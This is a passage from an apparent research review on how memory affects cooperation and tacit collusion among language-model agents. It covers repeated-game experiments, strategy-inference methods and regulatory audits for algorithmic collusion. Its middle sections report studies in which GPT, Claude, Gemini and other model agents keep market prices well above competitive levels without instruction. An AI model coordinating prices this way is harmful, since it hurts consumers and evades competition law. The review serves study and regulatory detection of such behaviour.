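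*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025) describes a related test in which the opponent switched strategies mid-game and the models responded within a few rounds. A brief defection reveals more than a lasting switch because it shows whether an agent forgives as well as whether it notices a change.

The match has to continue long enough after a defection to show whether the punishment is permanent or temporary. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with an 80 per cent chance of another round. When the players couldn't chat, GPT-5.2 almost always punished a defection, and in roughly 60 per cent of cases it kept punishing until the match ended. But the expected length of a match was only five rounds, so these punishments could have been grim trigger or temporary punishments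 cut short by the end of the match.

### Changing one kind of memory at a time

An agent can draw on the history it sees, notes it writes for itself and whatever it can hold internally. A language model normally carries nothing from one round to the next except the text in its prompt, so researchers can control the history and notes directly.

Researchers can vary the visible history by showing the model only the last m rounds. Payne and Alloui-Cros showed at most twenty past moves, gave every model the same prompt and allowed no other memory. Cutting the history also shortens the prompt, which may itself affect how a model plays, so researchers can fill the gap with irrelevant text of the same length. They should also remove timestamps and any numbering of the rounds, which the model could use to track time.

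The format of the history should also stay the same. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) separates three features of how a history is described: how much the description reveals about actions, how much it reveals about rewards, and how much it compresses the record. Replacing a transcript with a summary may change all three.

Agents that can keep notes need a separate test condition, because even a one-character note, chosen from 64 characters, can multiply the number of states available to an agent by 64. It can also preserve a fact about round 1 long after the agent can no longer see that round. A model's written reasoning works as a note if it stays in the prompt for later rounds. Files, logs and saved conversations can also work as notes.

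Internal capacity is the hardest to vary. Two models of different sizes usually also differ in their training, and Payne and Alloui-Cros caution that even models they placed in the same tier had different architectures. A comparison can show that one model needs less visible history than another, but not that size is the reason.

The instructions and the stated chance of another round must stay fixed throughout the test. The order in which the prompt names the players can also affect the results. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy et al., 2025) found that the agent named first was more inclined to always defect. Researchers can cancel out such effects by swapping the player order and the labels of the two moves in half of the matches.

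### Counting states from behaviour

The rule for counting the states of a known strategy also works on observed behaviour. If two histories lead an agent to play differently against the same later moves by its partner, they must have left the agent in different states. Suppose an agent punishes a defection for three rounds, and its partner defects at most once.

| Partner's defection | Agent's next move | Second move | Third move |
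|---|---|---|---|
| None | C | C | C |
| In the latest round | D | D | D |
| One round earlier | D | D | C |
| Two rounds earlier | D | C | C |

No two rows are the same, so the agent must use at least four states to distinguish the four histories. Comparing only the next move would have revealed only two states.

Real agents are less consistent, so researchers have to compare cooperation rates over many plays. For rates p₁ and p₂, the number of plays needed after each history is about

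n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The value of a is 1.96 if the researcher accepts a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist, and b is 0.84 for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing a cooperation rate of 90 per cent from one of 50 per cent requires n = 7.85 × 0.34 / 0.16 = 16.7, rounded up to 17 plays per history.

Four histories make six pairs, so there are six chances of finding a false difference. The simplest correction divides the 5 per cent risk by six, which raises a to 2.64 and n to 26, for a total of 104 plays. Ten histories make 45 pairs and need 36 plays per history. Smaller differences take many more plays to detect. Telling 90 per cent from 80 per cent takes 197 plays per history even without a correction.

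The formula slightly underestimates the required sample size when samples are this small. A common variant, which assumes a single shared rate when it allows for chance differences, gives 20 and 31 instead of 17 and 26.

Each play should be a separate match, because moves within a match depend on one another. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, 26 copies of that prompt amount to one observation, so the researcher has to vary irrelevant details such as the names of the moves.

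A machine can cooperate at different rates after different histories without having a separate state for each one. For example, a two-state machine that changes state at random could cooperate 90, 70 and 50 per cent of the time after three histories, because its chance of being in the cooperative state varies. To avoid overcounting states, researchers can leave out any history whose row of rates equals a weighted sum of the other rows, with weights that add up to 1 and may be negative. All four rows in the table pass this stricter test.

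The count of states is always a lower bound, because another history might reveal another state. No finite test can rule out an agent that changes its behaviour after more rounds than the test includes.

### Estimating strategies from recorded play

Researchers often have only records of play and can't choose the histories that players face. Romero and Rosokha (2023) distinguish two ways to find the strategies behind such records: asking the players, or inferring strategies from their actions. Language models are easy to ask, but a player's stated strategy may not match what it does. In Anwar and Georgalos's matches with chat before every round, players who threatened punishment followed through only half the time when their partner defected.

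Strategy frequency estimation, which Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette introduced in 2011, starts from a list of candidate strategies. It assumes that each player uses one of them but makes the wrong move with a small probability γ. The probability of a player's moves under a given strategy is then

(1 − γ)^(moves that fit) × γ^(moves that don't).

The method finds the share of players using each strategy, and the value of γ, that together make all the recorded moves most likely.

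If the partner defects only in round 5 of a ten-round match and the agent defects only in round 6, tit for tat fits all ten of the agent's moves. With γ at 0.05, the probability of those moves under tit for tat is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Permanent cooperation misses one move, which lowers the probability to 0.03. Grim trigger misses four, which lowers it to about five in a million. But if the partner had never defected and the agent had always cooperated, the probability would be 0.60 under all three strategies, and the match could not show which one the agent was using.

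This problem is serious in practice. Anwar and Georgalos count a round as informative only if someone has already defected in the match. When people could chat with GPT-5.2, about 16 per cent of rounds were informative, compared with 46.5 per cent without chat. Tit for tat's estimated share of GPT-5.2's play fell from 90 per cent without chat to 47 per cent with one chat before the match, while grim trigger's rose to 43 per cent. Anwar and Georgalos attribute this variation to the histories the model encountered, and do not conclude that it changed its strategy.

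More rounds don't help if nothing new happens in them. *Data-Driven Dynamic Decision Models* (2016) tested a method for estimating automata on simulated games of 4,000 rounds. Only six of the ten entries that describe tit for tat or grim trigger were identifiable, because deterministic players soon repeat the same moves. Forcing players to deviate produces the missing histories.

The list of candidate strategies also affects the answer. Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber estimated that 55 per cent of the participants in one of Dal Bó and Fréchette's treatments used tit for tat. Using the same data, Yves Breitmoser estimated that 90 per cent used a single type of randomized strategy.

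Automaton inference can search a larger set of strategies. Warnick and Slonim (1999) built the smallest machine that reproduces each recorded sequence of play. The later *Inferring repeated-game strategies from actions* (Engle-Warnick and Slonim, 2006) looks for a few machines that together explain many players. In the experiment, a first player could entrust 40 cents to a second player, who then had $1.20 and could keep it or split it equally. Participants first played matches with an 80 per cent chance of continuing after every round, then matches of exactly five rounds.

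Engle-Warnick and Slonim considered all machines with one or two states and a few larger ones. They counted a machine as fitting a match only if it reproduced every move the player made. To avoid fitting chance patterns, they added a machine to the set only if it accounted for at least another 5 per cent of matches, and they checked the result on different participants. A single machine, a version of grim trigger, was enough for the first player in the matches with a random ending. It fitted 72 per cent of the original matches and 67 per cent of the new ones.

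When Engle-Warnick and Slonim allowed every three-state machine, the first player's candidates increased from 18 to 180, but the share of random-ending matches that at least one candidate fitted rose only from 85 to 91 per cent. They judged this gain too small to justify the added risk of fitting noise. Their 5 per cent penalty applies to each machine in the set, not to each state, so it doesn't measure how many states a player has. They also couldn't estimate machines that make random errors, because the matches were too short.

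*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a fast method that extracts compact machines from records of language model agents and uses them to predict an agent's next step or a failure. The method learns only from sequences that occurred, so the machine would not include a punishment that nobody provoked.

Reading the records by eye also introduces bias. In the experiments in *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, people built machines to fit recorded play. When several strategies fitted equally well, they tended to choose one that punishes. Machines that didn't fit were usually more complex than necessary.

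### Classifiers for language model play

Huynh and colleagues trained several programs to recognize four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat, and win-stay, lose-shift. The training data were simulated matches, some with 5 per cent random errors. On the noisy data, the best program was a neural network that processes the moves in order. It identified the right strategy about 94 per cent of the time. They then applied it to ten-round matches between language models and kept only the matches where it gave one strategy a probability above 0.9 for each player.

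The 94 per cent applies to simulated players that used one of the four strategies, and a language model may use none of them. Grim trigger isn't one of the four, so a model that plays it will either be mislabelled or drop out of the analysis. The filter also removes the unusual play that might reveal a larger strategy. Ten rounds are often too few to tell the four strategies apart, so Huynh and colleagues used rules to add every other label that fitted.

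Their results are also inconsistent. They report that Llama 3.1 405B's most common strategy is win-stay, lose-shift, at 46.5 per cent, but conclude that the model frequently defaults to permanent defection.

Classifiers and frequency estimates are useful for sorting large numbers of matches, but they can't identify a strategy with more states than the largest one on their list. Huynh and colleagues' four strategies need at most two states, and the six that Anwar and Georgalos considered need at most three. Testing an agent on chosen histories is a better way to find out how many states it uses.

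### Disposition and ability

A model may cooperate because its training made it agreeable. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least 89 per cent of matches in every treatment, before its partner had done anything. Two agents that always cooperate would reach the highest joint payoff with no memory, so a test based on payoffs alone would put their memory threshold at zero.

Running the game with no visible history shows how often agents cooperate without memory of past rounds. If cooperation stays high, something other than memory sustains it. A second check changes the payoffs or the chance of another round until cooperation is no longer an equilibrium, at which point a self-interested player should stop cooperating. Anwar and Georgalos describe an experiment by Kasberger and colleagues in which two GPT-3.5 agents cooperated often but hardly responded to changes in the payoffs or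 the chance of another round.

The opposite mistake is to read defection as inability. When Huynh and colleagues told models to be selfish in a three-player game, the models contributed to the common pool at most about 2 per cent of the time. This is little evidence of how much cooperation they could have sustained under other instructions. To measure ability separately, researchers can tell the agent which strategy to play, such as a three-round punishment, and check whether it can do so with the memory it has. If an agent punishes when told to but not when left to choose, it has enough memory for the strategy but isn't disposed to use it.

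Prior knowledge complicates both measurements. Language models have read about tit for tat and the prisoner's dilemma, so they may recognize a familiar opponent after a few moves instead of working out its behaviour. Payne and Alloui-Cros tried to make memorized answers less useful by varying the chance that the game would end and including an opponent that moved at random. But their prompt used the standard payoffs and the labels C and D, which made the game easy to recognize. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* leaves the name of the game and the opponent's strategy out of its prompt. Unfamiliar payoffs and neutral labels would hide the game better.

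A threshold measured in a familiar game is valid for that game, because an agent in real use has the same prior knowledge of it. The threshold may be too low for an unfamiliar game. Different games also require different numbers of states even when agents have no prior knowledge, so researchers who want to generalize need to repeat the test in several games.

### Reporting the threshold

For a stated game, a curve with an interval at each point is better than a single number because it shows how sharply coordination changes with memory and how uncertain the estimate is. The figures below are invented to show the format. In this example, agents play 40 matches without notes at each length of visible history, and a match counts as a success only if the agents cooperated and also answered a forced defection.

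| Visible history (rounds) | Matches with coordination | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 4–23% |
| 1 | 15% | 7–29% |
| 2 | 55% | 40–69% |
| 4 | 85% | 71–93% |
| 8 | 88% | 74–95% |

With a cut-off of half the matches, one round of memory is clearly too little and four rounds are clearly enough, but the interval for two rounds includes the cut-off. The threshold is therefore more than one round and at most four, for this model, prompt, set of payoffs and chance of another round. Running more matches at two and three rounds would narrow this range.

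The curve may also fall back after rising, for example if a longer history lets agents count to a known last round, so researchers should test well beyond the first crossing. If they find a second threshold, they should report it too.

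## What tests of language model agents have found

Language model agents can keep prices well above the competitive level without any instruction to collude. In simpler games, many need to see only one or two past rounds to cooperate, and they often cooperate less when they can see more rounds.

### Pricing without instructions to collude

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) placed two agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learners. The agents chose prices simultaneously in each of 300 periods. Each agent's prompt listed its unit cost, a price ceiling, and the last 100 periods of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits. It also included notes the agent had written for itself in the previous period. The agents didn't know the demand formula or that their rival was a computer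 program, and they could communicate only through their prices.

Fish and colleagues told the sellers to maximize long-run profit. They added either a warning against actions that undermine profitability or a note that a seller usually sells more by pricing below its competitor, and ran each version 21 times. Prices settled above the competitive level in both versions. With the warning, profits came close to the monopoly level, and some sellers charged more than the monopoly price. With the note, each seller's profit averaged 28.6 per period at the end of the run, compared with 22.3 under competition and 33.7 under monopoly, so the collusion index was about 0.55. The runs lasted only 300 periods, whereas Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners took around a million rounds to settle.

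In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.93. Two sellers who always charged 1.79 would have a collusion index of about 0.89.

The GPT-4 agents all had the same amount of memory, 100 periods of history and some notes. This was enough for high prices, but the experiment did not test whether less memory would also be enough.

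It is also unclear how far the high prices depended on punishment. Fish and colleagues estimated how each seller's price varied with both prices in the previous period. With the first prompt, a seller charged about 1 cent less after its rival had charged 10 cents less, and about half of any change carried over to the next period. With the second prompt, the response was only about 0.2 cents. They consider this pattern consistent with reward and punishment, but the response looks too weak to deter undercutting. If both sellers charge $1.80 and one cuts its price to $1.70 for a single period, it immediately gains about 2.8 in profit and loses only about 1.1 over all later periods from the response estimated for the first prompt. These estimates come from ordinary play, and a sudden cut might provoke a stronger reaction.

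The agents' own notes also affected their prices. Fish and colleagues returned to early periods of finished runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and erased its other notes. The agents then charged about 4 cents more on average. Sentences in favor of undercutting lowered prices by about as much. An agent may therefore keep its price high because it has notes about avoiding price wars, even if its rival would hardly react to a cut.

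### Longer histories and less cooperation

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how many past rounds agents could see, using limits of 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80. They tested seven open models in four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game in which players contribute to a shared pool, a trust game, and the traveler's dilemma, in which cooperating means naming the highest claim. Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds. The agents were told that another round was very likely, typically with a probability of 99 per cent. They were also told to maximize their long-run total and to reason step by step before each move. Each combination of model, game and history limit ran three times.

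The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves in five of the 28 combinations of model and game.

| Model and game | 0 rounds | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prisoner's dilemma | 36.0 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-3-12B, public goods | 8.2 | 0.0 | 74.0 | 75.4 | 75.0 | 53.0 |
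| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 0.0 | 72.5 | 75.4 | 50.4 | 23.1 | 4.0 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B, traveler's dilemma | 35.2 | 0.4 | 99.2 | 98.5 | 97.4 | 100 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, all seven models cooperated at least 99 per cent of the time when given one round of history. With no history, their cooperation rates ranged from 3 to 82 per cent. Some models, including Gemma and Llama 4 Scout, needed two rounds in other games. These thresholds are about as low as the theory allows, since grim trigger and the shortest punishment both require remembering one round. However, high cooperation alone doesn't show that the agents would have punished a defection.

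Cooperation fell with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, cooperated 85 per cent of the time when it could see three rounds, but only 36 per cent with five. If the cut-off is half of all moves, it has two thresholds: cooperation rises past half between zero and one visible round, and falls below half between three and five. Liu and colleagues class the other ten combinations as immune because cooperation stayed high. With only three runs per setting, some averages are imprecise. For example, Llama 4 Scout cooperated 46 per cent of the time in the public goods game with 80 visible rounds, but the standard deviation across runs was 24 percentage points.

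A longer history keeps old defections in view. Language models choose their moves partly at random, so even a cooperative agent may occasionally defect. Clearing that defection from the visible history takes two rounds of mutual cooperation if the agents see the last two rounds, and 80 if they see the last 80. Any retaliation in the meantime adds another defection.

The long histories also made the prompts longer, which might have confused the models. To separate the two explanations, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds visible in the trust game but replaced most of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. When only the latest two rounds were real, cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. The recovery was smaller when they left in more real rounds. Prompt length therefore can't explain the whole decline. But the invented records also gave the agents evidence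 that their partner was trustworthy, so the test doesn't show how they would respond to a long, neutral history.

Another test paired agents that ran on the same model, one of which saw two rounds of history and the other 80. In the trust game, the extra memory led agents to defect more than their partners did. With Llama 4 Scout, their cooperation rate was 28 percentage points lower.

### Reasoning about the future

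The models that kept cooperating wrote more about long-term benefits and less about past events and risk. To test whether this reasoning affects cooperation, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on selected examples of future-focused reasoning from the public goods game. The table shows how often the model cooperated when it could see 80 rounds.

| Game | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
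| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3% | 100% |
| Public goods | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% |
| Trust game | 34.8% | 100% |

The improvement extended to three games outside the training data with different names for the moves, so the model hadn't simply memorized which label to choose. It may still have learned to cooperate regardless of what its partner does. Liu and colleagues selected the training examples for their style of reasoning, not the move that followed, but 98 per cent ended in cooperation. Making the partner defect would show whether the trained model still responds to defection.

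Reasoning could also reduce cooperation. With 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round when it chose its moves without writing out any reasoning, but only 6.9 per cent of the time when it wrote out its reasoning. This is an extreme case, because Liu and colleagues selected the game in which reasoning hurt each model most. They suggest that agents that reason at length list past defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify.

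### Memory in a moving population

Cooperation fell even faster in an experiment from *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026). In it, 100 agents built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash moved around a two-dimensional space and played the prisoner's dilemma with everyone nearby. Agents could approach cooperators and move away from defectors. In the main version, each agent also had randomly drawn scores for personality traits such as agreeableness.

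| Past interactions remembered per neighbour | Cooperation with personalities | Cooperation without personalities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 96% |
| 1 | 26% | 83% |
| 2 | 14% | 75% |
| 3 | 8% | 51% |

Agents with no memory gathered in large, stable groups of cooperators. When agents remembered one interaction, groups repeatedly formed and collapsed, and when they remembered three, they scattered and defected. Cooperation fell much more steeply as memory increased when the agents were assigned personalities. Hishiki and colleagues attribute this to agents with low agreeableness or high anxiety, whose defections spread distrust.

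The row for zero isn't comparable to a two-player game with no history, because these agents could always see whether each neighbour was currently cooperating, which is roughly equivalent to remembering one round. This may explain why cooperation was highest at zero here, while most models in Liu and colleagues' experiment needed some history first.

The simulation also reversed 3 per cent of all moves at random. An agent with 17 neighbours who all intend to cooperate would see at least one accidental defection about 40 per cent of the time if it looked only at their current moves. If it remembered three interactions with each neighbour, it would see one about 80 per cent of the time. Longer memory therefore exposes an agent to more accidental defections, and an agent that treats each one as deliberate will soon stop cooperating. The agents' written comments about the past did become more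 negative with longer memory, even in the first 30 steps.

### How this fits the theory

In theory, longer recall should not hurt players in games like these, which have no known last round, because they can ignore the extra rounds they remember. Wang and Wu rely on this to show that longer recall never lowers the worst-off player's expected payoff. But a language model responds to whatever is in its prompt and may give old defections too much weight.

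The theory concerns what players with a given memory can sustain, and the experiments show that language models often fail to sustain it, so the two don't conflict. Finite automata that punish for a fixed number of rounds cooperate again because their rules specify when punishment ends. Many of the tested models seem to have no such rule and cooperate again only once the defections have dropped out of the visible history. For these models, a limit on visible history ends the punishment, as extra states would in an automaton.

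If an agent cooperates when it can see two past rounds but stops cooperating when it can see five, it has enough memory for the strategy but uses it badly. A different prompt or further training might remove this upper threshold without changing the memory.

### Unequal sellers

Agents in a real market may differ in what they can see, how far ahead they plan and how capable they are. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested these differences one at a time in agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They first checked that the agents could find the monopoly price and the competitive equilibrium to within 5 per cent, then measured how far prices rose above the competitive level in repeated play.

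| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more price data than the other | 7% |
| One with 32 billion parameters, one with 14 billion | 21% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Unequal access to data is the condition most closely related to memory. When sellers had unequal access to competitors' past prices, prices rose only about a third as far as they did with equal access. A seller that can't see a price cut can't reliably punish it, but the disadvantaged seller still had some way to detect one, because its own sales fall when a rival undercuts it.

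The difference in model size had almost no effect on the final price, though the agents took much longer to reach it. The larger model set the high price and the smaller one followed. The larger model had only a little more than twice as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the smaller one. A much weaker partner might not have been able to follow.

The 36 per cent for three sellers doesn't necessarily mean that they colluded more than two sellers did. In the market that Calvano and colleagues used, the monopoly price is 31 per cent above the competitive price for two sellers, 46 per cent for three and 54 per cent for four. The same percentage can therefore represent less collusion when there are more sellers.

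### The cheapest models of four providers

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in a version of the same market and gave each one the cheapest model from one of four providers. Each agent saw the last 20 rounds and could keep a plan and an insight of up to 40 words each. The models used as little reasoning as their settings allowed. The last column of the table pools all the markets that included a given model, and the other columns cover only markets in which all four sellers used the same model. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

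| Model | Collusion index | Average price | Cut its price after a new undercut (from round 31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.79 | 1.91 | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.72 | 2.29 | 22% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.24 | 1.51 | 31% |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.15 | 2.62 | 30% |

Claude captured 79 per cent of the extra profit available to a monopolist, Gemini 72 per cent, DeepSeek 24 per cent, and GPT none. The GPT sellers missed out because their prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly level that they lost customers, not because they competed. Prices were also too high in four of the 20 Gemini markets, where they stayed at 3.00, the opening price of every Gemini seller.

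The Claude and Gemini prices don't appear to depend much on punishment. Claude sellers always opened at 2.50, and prices in both kinds of market fell during roughly the first 30 rounds and then mostly stayed the same. After that, a newly undercut seller lowered its price in the next round only about one time in five. Lee counted any difference of at least a cent as an undercut, so the agents might have responded more often to a large cut. Sellers had an incentive to make a large cut, since one that dropped to 1.50 while the other three charged the monopoly price would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34.

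When sellers don't respond to a rival's lower price, the rival can benefit. In a market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. This small difference shifted about a quarter of the possible collusive gain from each Gemini seller to each DeepSeek seller, even though both models had the same amount of memory.

Mixing models did not consistently reduce collusion. The collusion index was 0.92 with two Claude and two Gemini sellers, and 0.02 with one seller of each of the four models. Two GPT sellers were usually enough to keep prices from settling; prices settled in only 6 of the 60 markets that had two. After Lee corrected for the number of comparisons, only the market with all four models differed significantly from the single-model markets it was compared with, and only on one of two tests.

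### Nine models with one round of history

The agents in *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026; a different Lee) had much less information. Each saw only the previous round's prices and its own total profit so far. Copies of the same model competed for 300 rounds.

| Model | Index with two sellers | Index with three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
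| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.55 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | −0.68 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.89 | not tested |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | −0.59 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 |

In Lee and Park's experiment, two Claude Sonnet 4.5 sellers earned nearly the full monopoly profit when they could see only one round of prices. This fits Calvano and colleagues' finding that Q-learners can collude with one round of recall. But Lee and Park measured profits, not how the sellers responded to a forced price cut, so the sellers may have charged high prices without being ready to punish a rival for undercutting them.

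The estimates for three sellers come from six runs per model and vary widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, averaged 0.41 with one of the two prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.69. The gap between the three commercial models and most of the open ones is much clearer than the order within either group. Lee and Park also studied whether a monitor could detect collusion from the agents' written reasoning.

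### Capability, disposition or prompt

The negative figures suggest that an agent needs a minimum of competence before it can collude. Sellers with an index below zero earned less than they would have under ordinary competition, so they had not learned to price profitably. Part of the reason may be that a running total doesn't show how much the last price earned. Fish and colleagues screened for competence by first testing how well models priced as the only seller in a market, and they chose GPT-4 because it did best.

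Above that minimum, larger models don't reliably do better. Qwen-2.5 did worse with 32 billion parameters than with 14 billion, and Mistral, with 7 billion, did better than both. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated fully in the prisoner's dilemma with 80 visible rounds, while GPT-OSS-20B mostly defected. But in the public goods game, both cooperated only about 5 per cent of the time.

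*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* compared 25 models and found that the developer predicted cooperation better than size, reasoning ability or generation did. OpenAI's "mini" models became less cooperative with each generation, cooperating 50.3 per cent of the time in the GPT-4o generation, 38.5 per cent in GPT-4.1 and 6.3 per cent in GPT-5. Cooperation by Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 per cent in Gemini 2.0 to 28.5 per cent in 2.5 and 56.8 per cent in 3. Both developers' models became more capable over this period, so capability alone can't explain the changes.

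The same study shows that models with enough memory to count rounds may still differ in how they treat a known last round. The agents knew that a match lasted ten rounds and could see its full history. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9. It never cooperated in round 10, as expected of a self-interested player who can count. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round. These figures come from a single trial against each fixed strategy, so they are less reliable than those for the smaller models, which also played one another.

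How readily the same model cooperates or colludes depends heavily on the set-up. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8.3 per cent of the time in that study, but 83 per cent of the time in Hishiki and colleagues' moving population, where agents remembered one interaction and had no assigned personalities. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a collusion index of 0.19 with three sellers in Lee and Park's market and 0.79 with four in Lee's, although more sellers should make collusion harder. The agents in Lee's market had a longer history and could keep notes, but the prompts, the amount of reasoning and the rounds used to calculate the index also differed, so we can't attribute the higher figure to memory.

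Prompts can also have less effect than theory predicts. Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should make collusion harder. The average price only fell from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents wrote about price wars more often than before. When Keppo and colleagues instead specified how far ahead each agent should plan, short-sighted agents priced competitively. A vague preference for early profits may not have been strong enough.

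The results suggest that agents need only a low level of competence to coordinate tacitly, and that above it, training and set-up matter more than capability. Coordination that is harder than charging a constant high price, such as a long unequal cycle or a secret shared with only one of two rivals, could still require more capability.

### How current the tested models are

None of these experiments used models from the same generation as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, the strongest public models in December 2026. The most capable models tested, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played the prisoner's dilemma and other standard games, but not the pricing games. Among the pricing agents, GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, and in September 2026 Lee tested the cheapest models available from their providers, with reasoning turned off or set to a minimum.

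Both GPT-4 and the much newer GPT-5.2 charged high prices, which is some reason to expect the same from later models. It is less certain that long histories reduce cooperation in current models, because the evidence comes from open models with at most 120 billion parameters and from Gemini 2.0 Flash. Several of those open models kept cooperating when they could see 80 rounds of history, so a stronger model might do so more often. But cooperation has risen in one developer's newer models and fallen in another's, so researchers would have to measure a new model's thresholds directly.

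## Monitoring agents for coordination

A competition authority usually sees far less than the researchers who ran these experiments did, and may have only prices and sales. With more access, it could also query the sellers' pricing programs, run copies of them in a test market, or read the text the programs generate before setting a price.

### Prices and sales only

High prices alone are weak evidence of coordination, because costs or demand may be high. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, proposed a test that needs only one seller's own records. It estimates the seller's swap regret, which they call calibrated regret. This is how much more the seller would have earned per round by replacing each price it used with the best alternative, if its rivals' prices had stayed the same:

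regret = Σₚ max_q (1/T) Σₜ πₜ(p) × [(q − c) xₜ(q) − (p − c) xₜ(p)].

Here T is the number of rounds, πₜ(p) is the seller's probability of choosing price p in round t, c is the cost of a unit, and xₜ(q) is how much the seller would have sold at price q in round t.

A cartel produces regret even when its members act in their own long-term interest. In the market that Calvano and colleagues used, two sellers who both charge the monopoly price of 1.925 earn 0.337 each. Either could have earned 0.412 in that round by charging 1.66, so the regret is about 0.074. The threat of a price war may make the cut unprofitable in the long run, but the formula leaves out rivals' later responses. Hartline and colleagues intend this omission, because they regard prices that depend on punishment as collusive.

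The audit therefore doesn't require estimating the sellers' memory, and it can also detect high prices that don't depend on punishment. In the market that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues studied, it would flag the seller that draws its prices from a fixed distribution.

A seller observes its sales only at the price it charged, so the audit requires sellers to randomize their prices and record the probabilities. If a seller charged a price with probability 0.1 and sold 0.3 units, the auditor counts 0.3/0.1 = 3 units for that price in that round and none for any other price. Over many rounds, the average of these estimates approaches the true sales at each price. The auditor then calculates the seller's regret, using the cost within a plausible range that makes it lowest, and adds a margin for sampling error. The seller passes if the total is at most 2r, where r is the regulator's target.

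A pass means that, for some plausible level of the seller's costs, its prices were close to the best it could have charged. It doesn't show that the algorithm never colludes. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of a seller that tosses a coin to choose between a collusive algorithm and a competitive one, and passes if the competitive one runs. A failure doesn't prove collusion either, because a seller that prices incompetently also has high regret.

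The original audit required the seller to charge every possible price some of the time. The refined version drops this requirement and instead makes the assumption least favourable to the seller about any price it never charges. Sales at that price are assumed to equal those at the nearest lower price the seller does charge or, if there is none, to include every customer. A seller that always charges the same price will normally fail the audit because it has no evidence that other prices would have been worse.

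### How much data the audit needs

With k possible prices, a highest price of p̄, a lowest probability of π for any price in use and an error risk of α, the audit's guarantee holds after

T = 2 ln(2k²/α) × (k p̄/r)² × (1/π + 1)²

rounds. To fail the seller who charges the monopoly price, r can be at most 0.037. Suppose there are fifteen prices up to 1.97, the seller charges each at least 1 per cent of the time, and the error risk is 5 per cent. The formula then gives about 120 billion rounds. No seller could pass in less than a quarter of that time, because until then the error margin alone is above 2r. At one price per second, a quarter of the time is more than 900 years.

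With only three prices, each charged at least a tenth of the time, about 35 million rounds would be enough. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the audit needs a lot of data and suggest using it in online markets with very frequent sales. Experimenting more reduces the number of rounds needed but costs the seller money.

A seller that charges more than the competitive price can escape detection if the regulator is unsure of its costs. In a simulation for the 2025 paper, two Q-learners without memory usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in competition. At the first seller's true cost of 0.1, its estimated regret was about 0.012. If the regulator also considered a cost of 0.3 plausible, the estimate fell to about 0.003. The seller would then have passed a cut-off of 0.006, because its prices looked like those of a competitive firm with higher costs. This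 comparison leaves out the error margin, which would have made any seller fail after only a million rounds. Regulators can narrow the range of plausible costs by investigating the seller's costs.

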